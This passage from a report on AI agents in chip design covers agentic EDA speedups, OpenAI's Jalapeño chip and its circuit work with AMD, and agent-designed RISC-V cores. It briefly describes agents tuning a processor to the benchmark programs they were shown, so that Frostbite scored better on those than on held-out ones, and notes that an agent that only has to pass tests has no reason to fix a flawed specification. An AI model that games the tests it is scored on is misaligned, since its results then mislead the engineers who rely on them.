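| | Human or agent work | Simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 28 days | 7 days | 35 days |
| Vera only | 28 days | 4.7 days | 32.7 days |
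| Agents only | 1 day | 7 days | 8 days |
| Both | 1 day | 4.7 days | 5.7 days |

Vera alone makes little difference while people do most of the work. Once agents take over, simulation takes up most of the remaining time, so a faster processor becomes valuable. Futurum's *Cadence and Synopsys Accelerate Agentic EDA Race at Computex* (2026) makes the same prediction. Dean made a similar point at GTC, as Computer Weekly reported: people rarely mind how long a programming tool takes to start, but the delay holds up an agent that works much faster than they do.

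In this example the total speedup is about six times. For it to reach 40, either the simulations must have originally taken less than a day, or the agents must run many of them in parallel. Cadence says that each engineer's agents will run hundreds of simulations. But the 40-fold figure describes one loop, and a chip goes through many such loops before tape-out. The figure is also partly a forecast, since Cadence planned to offer the autonomous version to its first customers in the second half of 2026. Futurum notes that the EDA companies grade their own agents' autonomy and have published few audited results.

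Nvidia works with the other EDA companies in a similar way. In its July announcement, Nvidia (2026) says developers can use Nemotron 3 Ultra with Synopsys's verification agents and Siemens's Questa One tools. Siemens's agents also made library characterization more than ten times faster. This step measures speed and power, and it remains to be done after NVCell has drawn the cells.

Most design teams already use some AI for verification. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants in the company's survey had gone beyond trials, using AI mainly to find the causes of failures, write tests and analyze coverage. Only 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated into their work, and the survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI. This use has not stopped the fall in first-silicon success, though the fall might have been worse without it.

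### What an automatic check can miss

RTL suits machine learning because a computer can detect, often within seconds, that a design has failed a test, so a model can make thousands of attempts without a person grading them. Exercises are also easy to produce, since anyone who deliberately breaks a working circuit already has the right answer. NVCell and AlphaEvolve also benefit from automatic checks. An architect's decision about how much memory a GPU needs is much harder to learn from, because its results may not be known until customers use the chip two years later.

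These checks compare a design with its specification, so they can miss a problem in the specification itself. Suppose the four-slot queue is specified to ignore new values when it is full, but the team building the sender assumes that a full queue will make the sender wait. The queue passes all its tests with 100% coverage, and a formal proof confirms that it meets its specification. In the finished chip, the sender keeps sending while the queue is full, and the data is lost. An agent that only has to pass the queue's tests would have no reason to change anything.

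Such conflicts can go unnoticed for a long time. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes interactions between hardware, software and power management that involve different teams and may be undocumented until bring-up exposes them. In earlier surveys, design errors were the leading cause of logic faults, so agents that repair RTL address the largest group of faults. But Siemens (2019) also names changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications as a common problem.

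Using AI for every step could make some of these faults harder to find. Design teams often have different people write the RTL and the tests, so that one person's misunderstanding doesn't end up in both. If the same model writes both from an ambiguous sentence, it may misread it the same way twice, and the tests will pass. But an agent can read far more documents than an engineer has time for, and it might find that the specifications for the queue and the sender conflict. Someone would still have to decide which behavior was intended.

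Deng and colleagues faced this problem when they made their training exercises. A compiler could check that the code was valid, but not that it did what the specification said. They therefore had a language model score the match from 1 to 5, checked by hand that a sample of the scores was reasonable, and discarded every exercise that scored below 3.

### Dally's view of end-to-end design

In his June lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. NVCell saves 80 person-months, or about 1/450 of that. Even if Nvidia had ten programs that each saved as much, people would still have to do about 98% of the work.

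Dally also explained that the central circuit of a chip is easier to write than everything around it, such as the memory system and the network that connects the parts of the chip. He and a doctoral student had built a chip for comparing DNA sequences, and he said of its central circuit that "you could write the Verilog for that in an afternoon" (Verilog is a common language for RTL). The problems that ACE-RTL solves are closer to writing that circuit than to designing the rest of the chip, although other agents have since designed complete small processors.

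Dally imagines that a group of specialized agents will eventually divide up the work of designing a chip, much as Nvidia's teams do today, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia still has to emulate its designs and run experiments on them, and he considers it a distant goal to design a GPU from a single request. In June he was still encouraging students to go into hardware, because he expected AI agents to take over entry-level coding jobs and leave more opportunities in hardware design.

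## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and its circuit work with AMD

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is the clearest case so far of AI helping to shorten the schedule of a whole AI chip. In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that its models sped up parts of the work and that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The company believes no advanced high-performance custom chip has been developed faster. Nvidia and Google have reported large savings on single tasks, such as drawing standard cells or tuning a kernel, but neither has published how much sooner those savings let it finish a GPU or TPU.

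### Nine months or twenty

The nine months start with the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a conference talk by Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, and two colleagues. By then the architects had decided roughly what the chip should contain. Just under 20 months passed between their first concept, in late 2024, and the first silicon coming back from the factory. In *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months to tape-out from an even earlier start, when OpenAI began hiring the team.

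| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | First chips reach the lab |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes measurements |
| End of 2026 | Planned first use in data centers |
| 2027 | Production increases, mostly late in the year |

The February date comes from counting back nine months from tape-out. Accounts differ slightly on when the first silicon arrived. According to OpenAI's timeline, its coding agent Codex was running on the chip in early 2026, but SemiAnalysis wrote in late August that the engineers had worked with actual chips for only three months.

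In its June announcement, OpenAI also described the nine months as "from design to production". The chip had reached the factory by then but was far from volume production. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying it and planned to start deploying it by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis expects most of the output at the end of 2027, about three years after the first concept.

OpenAI tested the first version of the chip, A0, in August. A revised version, B0, was already in the factory, and SemiAnalysis reports that it does about 25% more work per watt and gives engineers better tools for tracing what the chip is doing. The nine months therefore produced a working chip, which OpenAI then chose to improve with another manufacturing run.

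### How this compares with other chips

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives the usual schedule for a chip like Jalapeño as one and a half to two years. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, based on Ho's account, that OpenAI halved the typical development time.

Whether that is right depends on where the usual schedule starts. If it also runs from first RTL to tape-out, OpenAI saved 9 to 15 months. If it starts when a company sets up the project, the fair comparison is with SemiAnalysis's 16 months, and the saving is only two to eight months. On the longest count, from concept to first silicon, Jalapeño doesn't look fast. OpenAI needed nearly 20 months, while Amazon's engineers switch on their first samples after about 18 months of work.

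Still, Amazon had already designed several generations of chips, while OpenAI was still hiring during the project. SemiAnalysis notes that first-generation chips are generally not competitive, but Jalapeño was. Matching an experienced team's pace on a first attempt is impressive, although it's a weaker claim than having the fastest development cycle ever.

### A small team and a large partner

OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people. Even 100 people working for the full 16 months would total about 133 person-years. Dally estimates that a new Nvidia GPU takes 3,000 person-years, over 20 times as much.

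Much of the difference has nothing to do with AI. OpenAI wrote the RTL, but Broadcom did the physical design from the gates onward, and the count of 100 engineers doesn't include Broadcom's. Broadcom also supplied networking technology, and Tom's Hardware cites Broadcom's reuse of existing logic as another reason for the speed. A block that has worked in earlier chips needs much less design and verification than a new one.

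The chip was also easier to design than a GPU in some ways. It only has to run language models, and because it has no predecessors, it doesn't have to run programs that customers wrote for older versions. SemiAnalysis suggests that this lack of older programs to support may have helped OpenAI.

### What the AI did for the schedule

In June, OpenAI credited the speed to close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's skill at implementing designs in silicon, and its own models, which accelerated parts of the design and optimization. In August, OpenAI explained in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the models helped the team explore different implementations and shortened the loop of designing, measuring and verifying.

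At the conference, Ho and his colleagues said they developed the specification through this loop rather than starting with a complete one. They simulated the chip's workloads, changed the RTL, checked the result, reviewed the physical design results, and then revised the plan. According to ServeTheHome, the team made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, after which engineers stop changing the logic so that the physical design can be finished.

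For example, suppose a simulation shows that the matrix unit often sits idle because data arrives too late, and an architect proposes a larger buffer. Engineers have to change the RTL, verify it, find out how much area and power the larger buffer uses, and run the simulation again. If a round takes two weeks, a team with ten weeks left before the freeze can try five ideas in sequence. If AI cuts the round to two days, the team can try 35 and start the last one two days before the freeze.

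OpenAI seems to have used the faster rounds partly to finish earlier and partly to get a better chip. In August it wrote that AI had helped optimize the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit in more computing performance "on schedule". This work improved the chip but did not bring tape-out forward.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reports. But neither of OpenAI's two posts gives the number of months saved, and no second team designed the same chip without AI for comparison. SemiAnalysis, whose staff visited the lab, takes the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but also credits a lot of money, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. AI probably saved some months, but the published evidence isn't enough to separate them from the months saved by Broadcom's experience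 or by a simpler chip.

### What Jalapeño can do

Jalapeño runs finished models and is not designed to train new ones. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that this leaves OpenAI highly dependent on Nvidia and others. The models that helped design Jalapeño also ran on other companies' hardware, including Nvidia's GPUs, which Jalapeño competes with.

In August, OpenAI compared the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which use the Blackwell generation of GPUs. It ran three open-weight models on a public benchmark, InferenceX:

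| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's advantage in peak work per watt | Response time, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds |

OpenAI calculated work per watt using each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño never sustained more than 550 watts in these tests. Nvidia's chips may also have used less than their rated power, so the true ratios could be higher or lower.

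Nvidia's systems also do better with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several pieces of text and the large model checks them at once. When the GB300 used this method on DeepSeek R1 and Jalapeño did not, Jalapeño's advantage fell to about 1.5 times in work per watt and 2.2 times in response time. Jalapeño should gain from the method too once OpenAI's software supports it.

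OpenAI provided the numbers, though SemiAnalysis watched some of the runs in the lab. SemiAnalysis considers the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair because Jalapeño uses a newer kind of memory, HBM4. It sees Nvidia's Rubin generation, which also uses HBM4, as the real competitor. Compared with Rubin's first published results, Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt but about the same amount per dollar. The benchmark also consists of single questions with 8,000 tokens (pieces of text) of input and 1,000 of output. Agents put different demands on a system because they work through many steps and keep returning to earlier text, and SemiAnalysis had not seen results for them.

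Most of this performance comes from how the chip moves data, and much less comes from smaller arithmetic circuits. Each group of cores sits next to its own slice of memory, and a separate fast network handles the most common exchanges between cores. SemiAnalysis attributes large power savings to this simpler memory system. The team's engineers made these design choices with the help of simulations.

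### Programming the chip

A new chip is useless without kernels, and OpenAI had to write all of Jalapeño's from scratch, some of them about 3,000 lines long. The engineers could test the kernels before they had any chips, using a simulator whose results are within 5% of the finished hardware's, according to SemiAnalysis.

AI's contribution is easier to measure here than in the chip's design. Using Codex with the GPT-Astra model, the team got the three models in the table running at high performance within two months, although none of them was in the original plan. Codex wrote the kernels for DeepSeek's form of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the earlier ones. OpenAI had never written kernels for this form of attention, and Codex had no help from the company's kernel engineers. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI's kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as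 existing kernels written by experts. SemiAnalysis saw the system's throughput more than double in some settings in less than two weeks.

This matters for the schedule because software can delay a chip that is otherwise ready. Rubin taped out a month before Jalapeño, yet SemiAnalysis found Jalapeño's software further along by August. But faster programming doesn't help much until the factory has delivered the chips, and that month OpenAI had only engineering samples, while Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers.

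### How OpenAI's models rewrote the circuits

OpenAI wrote about the arithmetic circuits again on November 18, 2026, in a post called *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. OpenAI's models had changed adders, multipliers and pipelines in Jalapeño's two main computing units: the matrix unit, which does the large matrix multiplications, and the vector unit, which applies one operation to a whole row of numbers, for instance to rescale them.

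Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and OpenAI says earlier generations of its models helped to design it. ServeTheHome mentions an internal model and XLS, an open-source language and compiler that began at Google. In XLS, an engineer writes what a circuit should compute, and the compiler produces the RTL and decides how to divide the work between clock ticks, so the engineer can quickly try a different version. The November post's tests on small RISC-V processors included GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model.

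Two invented examples illustrate such changes. To add three numbers, a circuit can use two complete adders in a row, each of which has to wait for its carries. Postponing the carries in the first step and resolving them all in the second makes the circuit faster and usually smaller. To multiply a number by 7, a circuit can add three shifted copies of it (4, 2 and 1 times the number), or it can subtract the number from 8 times its value. Chip designers have known both tricks for decades, but it is hard to find every place where one of them helps, and the best combination at a given clock speed.

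Designers can also save registers by changing where a pipeline stores its results. A long calculation may not finish within one clock tick, so designers divide it into a pipeline of stages, with registers between them to hold the intermediate results. Suppose a circuit stores two 16-bit numbers in 32 bits of registers and adds them in the next stage. If there is time to add them in the first stage instead, the circuit only has to store the 17-bit sum, which saves 15 bits. Jalapeño's matrix unit is a grid of small circuits that all do the same job, so a saving in one repeats across the grid. With 1,024 copies, the total saving would be 15,360 bits.

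Moving a register can also make a circuit faster. If one stage takes 0.7 nanoseconds and the next takes 0.3, the clock can't tick more often than every 0.7 nanoseconds. Moving the register so that both stages take 0.5 allows a faster clock. If the rest of the chip can't run at the faster speed, the designers can keep the original clock speed and use smaller, slower transistors in the stage that now has time to spare.

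Rewriting suits AI particularly well because the old circuit is an exact specification for the new one. For many blocks, software can prove that both circuits give the same output for every input. The proof is harder when the pipeline changes, since outputs may arrive on a different clock cycle, but the new circuit can still be compared with the old one. An agent that writes a new block from an English description has no such reference.

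Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes Brockman describing the method on OpenAI's podcast: "you take components that humans have already optimized and just pour compute into it". He said some of the resulting optimizations would have taken human designers weeks to find.

### The size of the savings

The vector unit's cell area (the total area of its standard cells) fell by about 13%, and the matrix unit's by about 10%. In August, SemiAnalysis had reported 8% for the vector unit and 10% for the matrix unit. The two vector unit figures may come from different stages of the work or use different measures of area, since a finished block also contains gaps between its cells.

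ServeTheHome reports a much larger gain from the conference talk, 56% over a human baseline for a multiplier of BF16 numbers. BF16 is a 16-bit format that stores a number as a fraction and a power of two. To multiply 12 (1.5 × 2³) by 5 (1.25 × 2²), the circuit multiplies the fractions and adds the exponents, which gives 1.875 × 2⁵, or 60. ServeTheHome describes the 56% as a gain in PPA but doesn't break it down into power, speed and area. The gain shrinks once the adders, registers and control circuits around the multiplier are included.

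OpenAI confirmed the improvements at bring-up, the first tests of the manufactured chips. The area was already known from the finished layout, so the tests were useful for showing that the rewritten circuits work and run at the intended speed. AI-designed circuits had passed this test before in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which contain thousands of them, but those were much smaller pieces of the chip.

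If the matrix unit took up 30% of Jalapeño's area and the vector unit 10% (both are guesses), shrinking them by these amounts would free 4.3% of the chip. By the same kind of estimate, making every adder on a GPU a quarter smaller would free 0.75%. OpenAI's gain is larger because its models worked on whole units instead of one type of circuit.

If each matrix unit is 10% smaller, about 11% more of them also fit in the same space. As with smaller adders, the extra units speed up the processing of a user's input but do little to speed up writing the answer. An 11% gain is useful but small compared with the 25% increase in work per watt from the B0 revision, or the differences of 50 to 90% between Jalapeño and Blackwell.

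### What AMD's 14% measures

OpenAI has since applied the same approach to AMD's chips. Its November post reported up to 14% better PPA on key blocks of AMD's GPUs. AMD has already taped out some of the changes. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, adds that the models are helping with AMD's new general-purpose processors.

That headline could give the impression that the whole GPU will be 14% better. The figure is the best result among certain blocks, and other blocks may have improved less or not at all. It also isn't a measure of speed alone, and it depends on how a company weighs power, performance and area against one another. One simple score is speed divided by power times area. Very different changes then give the same score:

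| | Speed | Power | Area | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit of everything | 3% higher | 5% lower | 5% lower | 14% better |
| Only smaller | Same | Same | 12.3% lower | 14% better |
| Only faster | 14% higher | Same | Same | 14% better |

A customer would hardly notice the speed gain in the first row, but the lower power use could matter in a large data center. The effect on the whole GPU also depends on how much of it the improved blocks make up. If blocks that draw 30% of the GPU's power use 5% less, the whole GPU uses 1.5% less.

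Even a 1.5% power saving would be valuable to OpenAI, one of AMD's largest customers. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations (OpenAI, 2025), and saving 1.5% of that would free 90 megawatts. Deployment of the first gigawatt, which consists of MI450 GPUs, is due to start in the second half of 2026. That is probably too early to benefit from changes that OpenAI first reported in November.

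### A year of progress in five months

OpenAI described the AMD result as "roughly a year of progress" in less than five months, meaning that engineers would normally take about a year to improve such blocks by a similar amount. It doesn't mean a year of progress in GPUs as a whole. The 5,000-fold gain Dally described for Nvidia's GPUs amounts to about a doubling every year, and little of it came from refining circuits.

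OpenAI's circuit work with AMD could improve AMD's next GPU without making it arrive earlier. Suppose AMD plans to tape out a GPU in month 24, because that is when verification will be finished and the factory will be ready for it. If OpenAI's models improve the arithmetic blocks between months 15 and 20, AMD still tapes out in month 24, and its customers get a better GPU on the same date.

The circuit work could make the GPU ready sooner only if AMD were waiting for it. If everything else were done and AMD refused to tape out until a block was 14% better, engineers would need 12 months and the models would need 5, so AMD would save at most 7 months. It would still have to verify the new block and fit it into the layout. But a company in that position would be more likely to accept a slightly worse block than to delay a flagship product for a year.

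The pace may not last, either. The models started with circuits that nobody had searched this thoroughly, and the easiest savings tend to come first, so they might find much less in another five months on the same blocks. But engineers rewrite many blocks for each chip generation, and stronger models may find changes that the current ones miss.

Synopsys may join this work through a planned project called GPT-Synopsys. An EDA company is a natural partner for OpenAI because testing a model's suggestions requires synthesis and verification tools. OpenAI and AMD have engineers who can connect a language model to these tools, but many smaller chip companies don't. If GPT-Synopsys gives those companies a ready-made system, they could make similar improvements without building their own.

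## AI agents that design a whole processor

Dally expects specialized agents to one day share the work of designing a GPU. No company has done that yet, but agents have designed much smaller complete processors from written specifications. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) described how an agent from their startup, Verkor, designed a processor core called VerCore. Another startup, Architect Labs, announced an AI accelerator called Redwood in August 2026, and in November OpenAI published tests of several of its models on small processors.

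Verkor and OpenAI both used RISC-V, a free public definition of the instructions a processor must carry out, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Redwood runs on an FPGA, an off-the-shelf chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure.

| | VerCore | Redwood | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 219 words of requirements | A specification | Existing RTL, or written requirements |
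| People's part | Wrote the requirements | Two architects wrote the specification | Wrote the requirements and the tests |
| Tools | Open-source simulator and layout software | Commercial EDA tools, the company's own proof software | Simulation, open-source synthesis |
| Effort | 12 hours | Under two weeks | About 112,000 tokens per run |
| Checks | Simulation, timing after layout | Simulation, formal proof, FPGA | Simulation, estimated clock speed |
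| Physical chip | None | None, only the FPGA version | None |

None of the three companies has published what its designs cost, or reported manufacturing one.

### From 219 words to a layout

Verkor required a five-stage pipeline. The stages fetch an instruction from memory, decode it, do the arithmetic, access memory and store the result, with each stage working on a different instruction at the same time. Verkor also set a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz and a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average, and told the agent to maximize the processor's score on CoreMark, a common benchmark for small processors.

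The agent started with a written plan for each stage. A second copy of the agent reviewed part of the plan by tracing short programs through the pipeline tick by tick, for instance a multiplication followed by an addition that needs its result. The agent then wrote the RTL one module at a time, and each module had to pass its own tests before the agent started the next.

To test the whole core, the agent ran programs both on the RTL and on Spike, a program that imitates a correct RISC-V processor, and compared the results. In one test, the third result should have gone into register 2, but VerCore wrote to register 5. The agent wrote a short Python script to find the mismatch and traced it back to a jump. By the time VerCore carried out the jump, it had already fetched the next instruction. It should have discarded that instruction but executed it anyway. In its report, the agent identified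 the faulty logic and the repair needed.

Once the test programs passed, the agent laid out the core with OpenROAD, an open-source program for physical design, read the timing reports, and revised the RTL. It completed layouts for several versions. Some lost two ticks at every jump and others only one, but saving that tick put more logic into the circuit's slowest path, which limits the clock speed. In an invented example where a fifth of all instructions are jumps and nothing else causes delays, the two-tick version needs 1.4 ticks per instruction and the one-tick version needs 1.2, so the two-tick version needs a 17% faster clock to keep up. The agent found that the one-tick version could run fast enough and chose it, as the designers of the MIPS, an early five-stage processor, had done.

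The best version runs at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the target, and scores 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare this to an Intel Celeron SU2300, a laptop chip they date to mid-2011. The comparison uses one benchmark, and VerCore is only a core. It has connections for caches, but the task did not include designing the caches.

The layout isn't ready for a factory either. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, the layout uses ASAP7, an academic design kit that models a 7-nanometer process. No factory produces chips with ASAP7, so manufacturing the processor would require repeating the physical design for a real process. Verkor planned to show an FPGA version at the Design Automation Conference, according to daily.dev.

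Tom's Hardware compared the 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months that a commercial chip usually takes. But those months include designing a whole chip and verifying it thoroughly enough to justify spending tens of millions of dollars on manufacturing.

### How much the people contributed

The 219 words contain a good deal of expertise. When Krishna and colleagues left out the limit on ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at jumps. When they included the limit, the agent added a counter to its tests and checked its own design. An engineer who didn't know to ask for this would have received a worse processor that passed every test.

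The language models also tended to treat RTL like ordinary software. In one case the agent reasoned that having fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, which doesn't follow, because one line can describe a lot of logic. When a version missed its timing target, the agent tried to add pipeline stages before looking for a simpler cause. It eventually corrected such mistakes using the timing reports, but this took more computing. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still need to guide the agent.

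Computing may be fairly cheap, though. Krishna and colleagues write that an agent has to keep track of its goal over "many tens of billions of tokens". At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens, 20 billion would cost $10,000. Hsu spent far less in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, working alone with one workstation and a consumer AI subscription. Hsu's agent designed a similar five-stage core that reached 1.55 GHz with the same academic kit. That core runs only the basic instruction set, without the multiplication instructions that VerCore supports.

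Both results may be partly due to memorization. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor's follow-up paper, acknowledges an objection from the industry that the models' training data may have included open RISC-V cores. A five-stage pipeline is also a textbook exercise. The new version of the agent spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data that a language model stores about earlier text. This is a better test because there were presumably few such designs to copy.

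### Redwood

Redwood is more relevant to AI hardware because it runs language models. Its developer, Architect Labs, had raised $24 million in June (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). The company intends Redwood for robots, drones and other devices with little power to spare. It has a grid of matrix and vector units joined by a network. The company's AI system wrote all of the RTL, tests, drivers and kernels.

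The two weeks seem to start from a finished specification, and Architect Labs hasn't published how long its two architects took to write it. An accelerator's specification settles many of the hard design questions, such as how much memory each unit gets and how the units exchange data. *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (芯智讯, 2026) reports that co-founder Ebrahim Hussain contrasts Redwood with the usual process, which he says takes over a year, about 100 people and hundreds of millions of dollars. Architect Labs hasn't announced a layout or a tape-out, so Redwood has not yet gone through the expensive part of that process.

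Redwood's verification went further than VerCore's. According to Architect Labs, the tests reached over 95% coverage in every block, and the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA had no bugs. The FPGA runs Redwood at 250 million ticks per second, far faster than a simulator could, so running real models such as Llama and Qwen on it is a serious test of the logic. The FPGA can't test the timing or power of the chip itself, which hasn't been made.

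For the same reason, Redwood's performance figures are projections. Architect Labs expects a version on Samsung's 8-nanometer process to have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, at a little over half the power. It measured the Jetson but extrapolated Redwood's figures from the FPGA. Peddie (2026) writes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the project "remains a prototype and a projection", which seems fair.

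Architect Labs also had an AI model running on Redwood look for ways to improve Redwood itself. 半导体行业观察's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) reports that the model found improvements to the circuit's timing and the kernels. This is a small hardware feedback loop, but the company hasn't said how large the improvements were, and the same model could have found them while running on a GPU. Hussain said the work was at a very early stage.

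### How fast the models are improving

OpenAI's tests are less impressive as chip design than Redwood, but they are the only ones here that compare several models on the same task. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose two small open-source cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In the first task, a model received a core's RTL and had to make the core execute more instructions per second. In the second, it received only written requirements and a template for the core's connections, and had to decide on the pipeline itself.

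A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. For the others, OpenAI measured instructions per clock tick on programs the model hadn't seen and multiplied this by an estimated clock speed. For example, a design that averages 0.25 instructions per tick at 800 MHz executes 200 million per second, while one that averages 0.8 at 700 MHz executes 560 million. The fastest design scored 1.0, and each model's score was the average over all its attempts, including the zeros.

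Hiding the test programs matters because agents can tune a processor to them. People chose 25 programs to test Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture that a startup's agents designed, and let the agents use ten of them for tuning, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, puts Frostbite's performance per watt at 4.59 times that of a simple conventional core, but only 3.83 times on the other 15 programs. These figures also predate manufacture.

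GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both of OpenAI's cores, using about 112,000 tokens per attempt. When improving PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the same model. GPT-6.1 Sol also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores. In early 2025, OpenAI was using o3-mini to help with Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits (郑, 2026, *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*). Less than two years later, its models could design a complete core for about $1 in tokens, assuming a price of $10 per million.

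A model's average score can double because fewer of its designs fail, even if the designs are no faster. If half of one model's designs fail and the rest score 0.6, its average is 0.3. A newer model whose equally fast designs never fail would average 0.6. OpenAI's results could reflect faster designs, fewer failures, or both, and fewer failures may be the more useful improvement.

All five models in the comparison scored higher when they started from requirements than when they improved the existing RTL. Starting from requirements, GPT-6.2 Astra scored over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. One possible explanation is that a model has more freedom when it doesn't have to preserve an existing pipeline. OpenAI suggests another, which is that the new cores could leave out features of the originals that did little for the score, such as performance counters and extra instructions. The generous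 area limit probably also helped, since PicoRV32's designers had deliberately kept the core small. 郑 notes that OpenAI, unlike Verkor, didn't check the timing after wiring.

### The distance to an AI accelerator

VerCore covers 2,809 square micrometers, the area of a square about as wide as a human hair. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly the density of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, that area would hold about 280,000 transistors. A Blackwell GPU has 208 billion, over 700,000 times as many.

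| | VerCore | Redwood | Current AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | About 280,000 (estimate) | Not published | 208 billion (Blackwell) |
| Main blocks | One core without caches | Matrix and vector units, a network | Many more such units, caches, memory controllers, links to other chips |
| Software | Existing RISC-V compilers | New drivers and kernels for a few models | Compilers, libraries and kernels for many kinds of program |
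| Power | Not published | About 13 watts (projected) | 700 to 1,400 watts |

Redwood's power is a rough figure, based on a maximum of 25 watts for the Jetson.

Large chips repeat the same blocks many times, and an agent has to design each block only once. Verkor's agent would therefore need less time for a Blackwell than the roughly 1,000 years it would take if design time grew in proportion to the number of transistors. The amount of code may not be a great obstacle either. Krishna and colleagues report that their agent worked without particular trouble on a much more complex processor with a 13-stage pipeline, and that codebases with millions of lines of RTL were manageable. However, the agent was fixing faults in that processor, which is easier than designing one. AI also looks promising for writing software, since it wrote Redwood's kernels and many of Jalapeño's.

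In a more ambitious RISC-V project, described in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person still made the large decisions. The person suggested features such as out-of-order execution, in which a processor works on later instructions while an earlier one waits. The agents did the detailed design and testing, and the person approved the work and decided when to stop.

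Memory is harder to design for a processor with several cores. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. The designers have to rule out this error for every combination of cores, caches and delays. VerCore can't have this problem because it is a single core that handles its instructions in order.

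A new accelerator is also harder to verify than VerCore was, because it has no ready-made program like Spike, which gave the agent the right answer for every instruction. Engineers can check the accelerator's arithmetic against a language model running on another chip, but they have no such reference for its network. Full-chip checks are also slow. Architect Labs says it can redesign, recheck and redeploy Redwood within 48 hours of a specification change, not counting full-chip runs, which have to wait for the EDA tools.

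Power delivery and chip-to-chip links involve physics that these projects could mostly ignore. A signal that leaves the chip at high speed picks up noise and distortion, so engineers have to measure it on real boards. AMD's MI355X is rated at 1,400 watts, according to ServeTheHome. At about one volt, that is about 1,400 amperes. When thousands of arithmetic units start work at once, the voltage can dip enough to make signals arrive late, even if the RTL is correct. An agent can simulate some of this, but it would need detailed models of the package, circuit board and power supply as well as the chip.

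## Nvidia's Rubin and the limits set by fabrication, memory and power

Even if an AI agent could finish a GPU design overnight, a factory would still have to make the chip. Nvidia had sent the designs for Rubin, its newest generation, to TSMC by August 22, 2025, and began shipping production systems almost a year later, in early August 2026. That is longer than the nine months OpenAI needed to get from Jalapeño's first RTL to tape-out.

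### From tape-out to running racks

Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in 72-GPU racks called Vera Rubin NVL72. The platform needs six new chips: the Rubin GPU, the Vera processor, and four chips that carry data within and between racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a visit to Taiwan that the company had taped out all six. According to TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025), TSMC makes the GPU and the processor on its 3-nanometer process, and both reportedly reached tape-out a quarter earlier than expected.

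| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By August 22, 2025 | Nvidia has taped out all six chips |
| October 2025 (plan) | TSMC starts trial production |
| January 2026 | Nvidia presents the six-chip platform |
| March 2026 (plan) | Nvidia completes the final design |
| Second quarter of 2026 (plan) | TSMC starts mass production |
| Early August 2026 | Nvidia starts production shipments |
| Late August 2026 | Racks run at five cloud companies |
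| August to October 2026 | Rubin brings in $20 billion |
| 2027 (plan) | Rubin Ultra |
| 2028 (plan) | Feynman, the next generation |

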